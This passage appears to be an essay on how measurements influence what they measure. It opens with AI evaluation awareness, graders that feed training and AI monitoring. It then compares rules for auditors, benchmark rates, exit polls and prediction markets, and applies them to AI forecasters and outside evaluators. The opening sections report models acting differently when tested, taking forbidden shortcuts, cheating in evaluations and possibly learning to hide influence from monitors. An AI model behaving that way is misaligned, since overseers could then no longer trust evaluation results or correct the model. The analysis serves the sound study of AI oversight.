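An evaluation can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour, so awareness makes the model look safer than it is. But Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the evaluations.

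Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions. Their explanation is that models may respond to what they think a test is for, and that some guess wrongly.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) at first seems to conflict with this. In the one environment tested, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added statement gives some information about what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked as a description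 of the objective. peralice calls the work very tentative.

An evaluator therefore can't correct for the reaction by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It can track the gap between tests and real use, as OpenAI has started to do, or make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, also from OpenAI, describes simulating how a new model would behave in anonymised conversations taken from an earlier model's use. Neither approach is complete, because real use of the new model may differ from the situations compared.

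### Grades that feed training

An evaluator affects the model it is grading when that model reacts to the test, and it affects the next model when its grades are used for training. Suppose the evaluator overrates long answers. The current model's answers deserve an average of 6.0 out of 10, and the evaluator gives them 6.5. The next model, trained on those grades, writes longer answers that deserve 6.2 and get 8.0. Training has raised the average grade by 1.5 points but the quality of the answers by only 0.2.

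The developer wanted the grades to change the next model, so banning that influence would make them useless for training. The measurement goes wrong because the developer also uses those grades to judge the result. A second evaluator whose grades never enter training could show that most of the improvement isn't real, as long as it doesn't also overrate long answers. Two evaluators built from similar language models might well share that bias, and human graders can have shared biases and interests of their own.

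A randomised test would show how much the grades change the next model, but each case would be a whole training run. Even for an effect as large as the hospital alarm's, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula would require nine runs with the grades and nine without. A developer could afford that only with small models, which may respond to grades differently from large ones.

In instrument tampering, the model changes the grade without changing its answers or the next model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has found models attempting to cheat in its evaluations. It treats the detected rate as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some attempts.

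| Effect | What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to observation | The present model's behaviour during the test | Compare the test with similar situations in real use |
| Training on the score | The next model | Use an evaluator whose grades never enter training |
| Instrument tampering | The grade alone | Have someone else regrade the original answers |

If the quantity being measured is the model's behaviour in ordinary use, only training on the score influences it. The other two effects make the grade a poor measure of that behaviour without changing it. All three can raise a grade at once, so a developer who sees only the grade can't tell them apart.

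AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, and reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If the developer also trains the monitored agent to avoid triggering the monitor's warnings, a fall in warnings may mean that the agent behaves better, or only that the monitor notices less.

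### Permitting one channel

The hospital could allow the alarm to influence patients through one announced channel and forbid every other influence. Let R be the report on the ward display, Z everything else the alarm does, and Y whether the patient actually deteriorates. The rule requires, for every report r and every other action z,

P(Y | do(R = r, Z = z)) = P(Y | do(R = r, Z = nothing)).

In words, once the report is fixed, nothing else the alarm does may affect the patient. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume something similar in order to learn from records, and the rule turns that assumption into a requirement. A draft for the hospital might read:

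1. The alarm estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate within six hours if nobody changes the treatment.
2. It shows this estimate on the ward display to the nurses responsible for the patient, who may change the treatment in response.
3. It may not affect the patient in any other way.

The third clause covers changing the rate of a drip or ordering a drug. To check for violations, the hospital could block every output of the alarm except the display on randomly chosen days. If patients' outcomes on those days differed from outcomes on other days by more than chance would explain, that would suggest a forbidden influence.

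This rule can distinguish the alarm from the bank forecast. A regulator could name bank supervisors as the only permitted readers and an emergency loan as the only permitted response. Publishing the same forecast to depositors would then break the rule, even if the forecast was accurate. The distinction depends on the regulator's judgement that loans are a better response than a bank run, and the rule requires someone to state that judgement before the forecast is issued.

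The main objection is that a system can use the permitted channel strategically. Suppose some patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 15% risk with it, and nurses treat anyone whose display shows more than 50%. Reporting 52% instead of 48% therefore leads to treatment and lowers the patients' actual risk by 35 points. An examiner could hardly detect the four-point difference between the reports, since the outcomes of even 100 untreated patients would give an estimate with a standard error of five points. An alarm that gained from either outcome could bring it about with reports that look honest, and the equation above would still hold.

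The hospital can reduce the alarm's opportunities to steer by fixing in advance when it reports and how it rounds, and by asking nurses to scale their response to the reported figure instead of acting at a single threshold. It can also check whether reports bunch just above or just below 50%. Designers can remove the incentive to steer by scoring the alarm only on reports withheld from the nurses, as with a counterfactual oracle, or by leaving the nurses' response out of its objective, as path-specific objectives do.

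These measures address the software, but its supplier can also have an incentive to make its alarms less accurate. If the hospital pays the supplier for every patient who recovers after an alarm, the supplier earns more by setting the alarm to overstate the risk, because many of the extra patients would have recovered anyway.

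## Rules that keep human measurers apart from what they measure

The hospital could remove that incentive by paying its supplier a fixed fee, as companies pay their auditors. Auditors, banks that report interest rates, government statisticians and pollsters all measure things that someone could gain from changing. Rules for them go back decades, and few define influence. The rules control who measures, how measurers earn money, how they produce a measurement, when they release it, and which quantities they may be paid to measure.

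### Who measures, and for what pay

US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent auditor. To decide whether an auditor is independent, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first asks, under its Rule 2-01, whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

- It gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest.
- It "places the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work".
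- It results in the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee.
- It makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) calls these factors general guidance and says the SEC will consider all relevant facts, so the rule works without an exact definition of independence.

The second factor is the most useful for AI. Suppose an accountant estimates the value of a client's warehouse and then audits the accounts that contain her estimate. If the estimate is wrong, she has to find her own mistake. Barring her from doing both jobs prevents her other work from affecting the accounts she checks. The evaluator breaks this rule when it grades a model that learned from its earlier grades.

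A contingent fee depends on the result. An auditor paid 1% of the profits it certified would earn more by certifying larger profits. Cook (1950) noted in a speech on auditors' independence that the accounting profession already prohibited contingent fees except in limited circumstances. It also barred accountants from giving an opinion on a business in which they had a financial interest. The SEC's rule now contains a similar ban on contingent fees. In an influence diagram, the ban removes the arrow from the result to the auditor's pay.

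By this standard, a proper scoring rule is a contingent fee, because the forecaster's reward depends on what happens. A fixed fee avoids the problem but gives the measurer no reason to be accurate. Auditors have such a reason because they can be sued, inspected or stripped of their licences. Chan similarly proposes paying a forecaster a fixed amount and relying on audits.

A fixed fee also leaves the auditor with a reason to please whoever might hire it again. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt the next year, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. The SEC has since tightened its rules on auditor independence and later modernised them, but TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) argues that they still need strengthening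 and that violations should have more serious consequences.

The best evidence that such rules can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings, and the auditors later earned more for accurate ones. These auditors were 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

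The factories with the new auditors also cut their pollution, so the audits influenced the quantity they measured, in a way the regulator wanted. The rules had removed the auditors' reason to please the factories but had not tried to stop the reports from having an effect.

Whether a measurer appears independent also affects whether people use the measurement. US rules expect auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected that someone was manipulating a market trusted its prices less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

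### How people build the reading

Sometimes the only people who know a quantity also have money at stake in it, as with LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Every working day, each large bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. When a panel had sixteen banks, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight. Loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

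No bank had to back its figure with a loan, so a trader could ask the colleague who submitted the figure to adjust it. If one of the middle eight banks raised its figure by a hundredth of a percentage point and stayed in the middle group, the average rose by an eighth of that. On contracts covering $100 billion for three months, the rise in the average was worth about $312,000. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and American authorities over attempts to manipulate LIBOR and a similar European rate, and other banks later paid more.

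As with the Paris weather sensor, a false figure counts as tampering with the instrument if the quantity being measured is what banks actually pay to borrow, but not if that quantity is the published rate.

In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published nineteen principles for benchmarks. Under one of them, administrators should base a benchmark on real transactions between independent buyers and sellers where these exist. The main replacement for dollar LIBOR does this, using overnight loans worth more than a trillion dollars a day. Other principles cover conflicts of interest and the conduct of anyone who submits data.

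To move a benchmark of this kind, a trader has to make real trades, which cost money and leave records. Even so, in 2014 regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion over attempts to manipulate currency benchmarks. The best known of these benchmarks was based on trades in a short period each afternoon, and traders could push the price by buying or selling heavily in that period. Using real transactions thus makes it harder to tamper with the instrument, but people can still change the reading by influencing the quantity itself. Similarly, if the greenhouse owner used the median of three thermometers, a lamp that reaches only one of them would no longer work, but a system that controls the heating could still change the reading.

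### When people learn the result

Official statistics and exit polls both have rules about timing, but for different reasons. A minister who sees last month's unemployment rate a day early can't change it, but someone in the minister's office could trade on it. Britain's Office for National Statistics ended this early access in July 2017. Before then, the pound had tended to move shortly before some releases in the direction the new figures would justify. Later research by Alexander Kurov and colleagues found less sign of this after the change.

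Publishing an exit poll while people are still voting can influence the result it is meant to measure. British law therefore makes it an offence to publish a forecast before the polls close if it is based on what people say after they have voted. A forecast published after the polls close cannot change any votes, and the public only has to wait a few hours for it.

Evidence from France suggests that the effect is worth preventing. Some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had made the result public, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Rebecca Morton and three colleagues used the change to estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

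Delaying a report helps only if people can still use it once the measured quantity can no longer change. A hospital alarm delayed by six hours would be useless, but a developer could wait until the next model had finished training to see a second evaluator's grades.

### What people may bet on

Prediction markets are the closest human parallel to a forecasting system with tools, because they pay people for being right and some of them can affect the outcome. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

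US law requires exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This rule restricts which quantities contracts can be based on. For example, a baseball pitcher can easily decide the result of his next throw, while a single trader can hardly change the national inflation rate. In terms of information flow, the rule excludes quantities over which anyone's potential influence is too large, though it sets no numerical threshold.

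According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), exchanges can certify for themselves that a new contract follows the law and list it without waiting for approval. They listed an average of five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. An exchange earns money from trading, so it has a reason to judge its own contracts leniently.

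In March 2026, the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation, Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports. The CFTC's examples, quoted in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), include contracts on injuries to individual players and contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as referees.

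The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule it proposed in June, gives another reason to be wary of contracts on referees' decisions. Referees have insight into those decisions but usually can't lawfully trade, and other people may have no good basis for a forecast. The price would then contain little information even if nobody manipulated the result.

### When every trader can affect the outcome

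Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, worked out what happens when traders can change the event they bet on. They imagine employees betting on whether their firm will finish a project on time. Each trader has a starting opinion and some private evidence, and chooses both a bet and an amount of effort, m. Positive effort helps the project and negative effort harms it. For each trader,

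log-odds of success = starting log-odds + everyone's evidence + everyone's effort.

Effort has a cost that rises faster and faster, and it costs as much to help the project as to harm it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that traders who bet on success help the project and traders who bet on failure sabotage it. Under their assumptions about risk, each trader keeps adding effort until

marginal cost of effort = (π − p) / A,

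where π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the market price and A measures the trader's aversion to risk. A negative value means that the trader works against the project. The further a trader's belief is from the price, the harder that trader works to change the outcome.

The main result is that opposing efforts usually don't cancel. Suppose there are two equally cautious traders, one with odds of success four times as high as the market's and one with odds a quarter as high:

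| Market price | Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Optimist's gap | Pessimist's gap | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | +30 points | −14 points | Helps the project |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | +30 points | −30 points | None |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | +14 points | −30 points | Harms the project |

The combined effort makes unlikely events more likely and likely events less likely. In the first row, if each trader's effort equals the gap written as a decimal (0.30 and −0.14), the price without manipulation would be 17.6%. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that with two traders, the combined effort never pushes the price past 50%.

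Proper scoring rules do the reverse, so a firm that replaced its scored forecaster with a market could exchange one bias for another. Both traders would also waste effort, even at a price of 50%.

The model assumes that helping and harming a project are equally hard, which is doubtful. The delivery forecaster can postpone a van with one email, but it can't clear the traffic. If sabotage is much easier, the combined effort could harm a project even when the market already expects it to fail. The model also assumes that traders take the price as given, so it leaves out attempts to move the price.

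*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied real markets inside Google, Ford and the industrial company Koch, where traders might have had other motives. The markets still improved on the firms' expert forecasts, in one case reducing the mean squared error by a quarter. This is good evidence that such markets can be useful, but weaker evidence that traders didn't manipulate the outcomes, because an employee who bets on a delay and then delays the project also makes the market more accurate.

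### Knowing a result and being able to change it

News reports often use "insider trading" for two different problems. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) calls them informational risk, where a trader misuses confidential knowledge, and structural risk, where a trader may be able to influence the event.

The television contest *Survivor* airs months after filming, so a member of the crew may know who won but can no longer change the result. In May 2026 ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that bettors on the exchange Kalshi had predicted the latest winner with remarkable accuracy, which led to suspicions of insider trading. A measuring system with the same knowledge would be doing its job, since people want forecasters to know as much as possible. A rule for such a system should therefore restrict its ability to change the result without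 limiting what it knows.

In April 2026 Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races: Ezekiel Enriquez in Texas, Matt Klein in Minnesota and Mark Moran in Virginia (ABC News, *Prediction market Kalshi suspends 3 congressional candidates*, 2026). According to Kalshi, Moran also bet on himself in a market on who would run for office that year, and then announced his candidacy. Kalshi wrote in its filing that he "had direct influence on the outcome of the underlying event".

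Kalshi banned all three for five years. Enriquez and Klein admitted breaking the rules and settled, with penalties of $784.20 and $539.85. Moran refused to settle, so Kalshi penalized him $6,229.30 and ordered him to give up any profits. He said he bet on his race because he wanted to get caught and see how Kalshi would respond.

Kalshi's head of enforcement called the bets "political insider trading", but they were of two kinds. Someone who bets on whether they will run controls the answer completely, while a candidate who bets on their own race only partly controls the result and may have no idea who will win. A bet on winning adds little to a candidate's reasons to campaign, but a bet on losing could be a reason to stop. Kalshi's rule forbids candidates to bet on their own races, so Kalshi doesn't have to prove that a candidate changed anything or meant to.

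Federal law is narrower. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule covers intentional or reckless deception, including the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty. As Levin and colleagues explain, it doesn't forbid trading just because the trader knows something others don't. This makes sense in commodity markets, where a wheat farmer knows more than anyone else about his own harvest and needs to insure it against a fall in prices. Attempted market manipulation can also be illegal, but an exchange's rules can cover conduct that prosecutors may be unable to pursue.

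It is hard to tell how well the exchanges enforce these rules. Kalshi checks names against lists of paid campaign staff and says it has prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading, ABC News reports. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. The increase could come from more cheating, more trading or better checks, and the figures don't include anyone Kalshi missed.

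US rules are still changing. From January 29, 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a CFTC rule described in Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). The CFTC approved another rule, which it had proposed in June, on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that this rule covers how the CFTC will judge contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts, and takes effect 60 days after publication. The June proposal exempted election contracts from this special review, but exchanges would still have to make sure that such contracts weren't easy to manipulate.

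### The formal notion behind each rule

Most of these rules correspond to one of the formal notions of influence, and each has a different gap:

| Rule | What it controls | Formal counterpart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Who measures | No path from the measurer's other work to the quantity | Pressure from a client who can hire someone else |
| Ban on contingent fees | Pay | No control incentive | Influence that earns nothing |
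| Listing rule for contracts | Choice of quantity | A limit on potential influence | Many small actions that add up |
| Benchmark principles | The reading | Protection against instrument tampering | Real trades that move the price |
| Exit-poll embargo | Timing | No path from the report to the quantity | Reports that people need sooner |
| Anti-fraud and manipulation law | Conduct and motive | Intended influence | Honest side effects, and intentions that nobody can prove |

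An inspector can often check the first five rules without knowing what anyone was thinking, which is an advantage over the last. For example, the inspector can read a contract to see whether a fee depends on profit, or look at a clock to see whether the polls have closed. Motives matter more when somebody has found a way around the other rules. Governments therefore use several rules at once. An auditor must not charge contingent fees or audit its own work, and can still be prosecuted for fraud.

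### What changes when the measurer is an AI system

Rules for human measurers assume that two measurers are separate. If three auditors each miss a fraud 10% of the time and make independent mistakes, all three miss it in one case in a thousand. Three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If they always do, and each misses the fraud 10% of the time, all three miss it in one case in ten. A ban on auditing one's own work should therefore treat all copies of a model as one measurer. It should probably treat versions trained from the same base model the same way, although it is unclear how different two models must be to count as independent.

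Copies also make the listing rule harder to apply. An exchange can ask whether one trader could change a result, but a forecasting system might run in a thousand places at once, and the small effects of each copy could add up. Checks on traders' identities would help only if they revealed that the same model controlled all the accounts.

Most penalties work on people because they want to keep their money and careers. A five-year ban would have little effect on a model that its developer plans to replace in six months. The law can instead fine the developer or the operator, which gives them a reason to supervise the system. A developer can also penalize the model in training, but only for influence that somebody detects, and the model may learn to hide its influence instead of avoiding it.

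In other respects, AI systems are easier than people to keep apart from what they measure. A firm can't stop an auditor from calling a client at home, but it can run an AI forecaster without network access and record everything it sends. The firm can also test a model in a way it can't test a human auditor, by running it thousands of times, changing only whether the model gains from the outcome, and comparing what it does.

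Forecasting tournaments will need such precautions if AI entrants can act as well as predict. For many purposes, organisers can just choose questions that no entrant can affect, such as what next month's inflation will be. But if the question is whether a website will publish a certain statement by Friday, an entrant that can email the website's owner could influence the answer. The organisers could bar anyone with direct influence over a question's outcome from forecasting it, as Kalshi does with its traders, or they could stop entrants from sending messages.

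### Outside evaluators of AI models

Rules for the people who test AI models have started to borrow from auditing. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the United States, California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

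*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, calls for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using deep access to information that companies don't publish. This access would make audits more informative, but it could also make auditors more dependent on developers. Even an auditor with a fixed fee has a reason to be lenient this year if the developer can refuse access next year.

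One remedy, based on Gujarat's experiment, is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to assign evaluators at random and recheck some of their results. The main objection is that few organisations can test the most capable models, so random assignment might select a poor evaluator. With only three or four qualified firms, each would also expect to evaluate the same developer again soon. Rechecking would still help, because it doesn't require many firms.

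Rules about ownership and fees would also miss a problem specific to AI. Evaluators often use language models to grade the answers of the model they are testing. A firm with no financial connection to a developer could still use the developer's model to grade that same model's answers.
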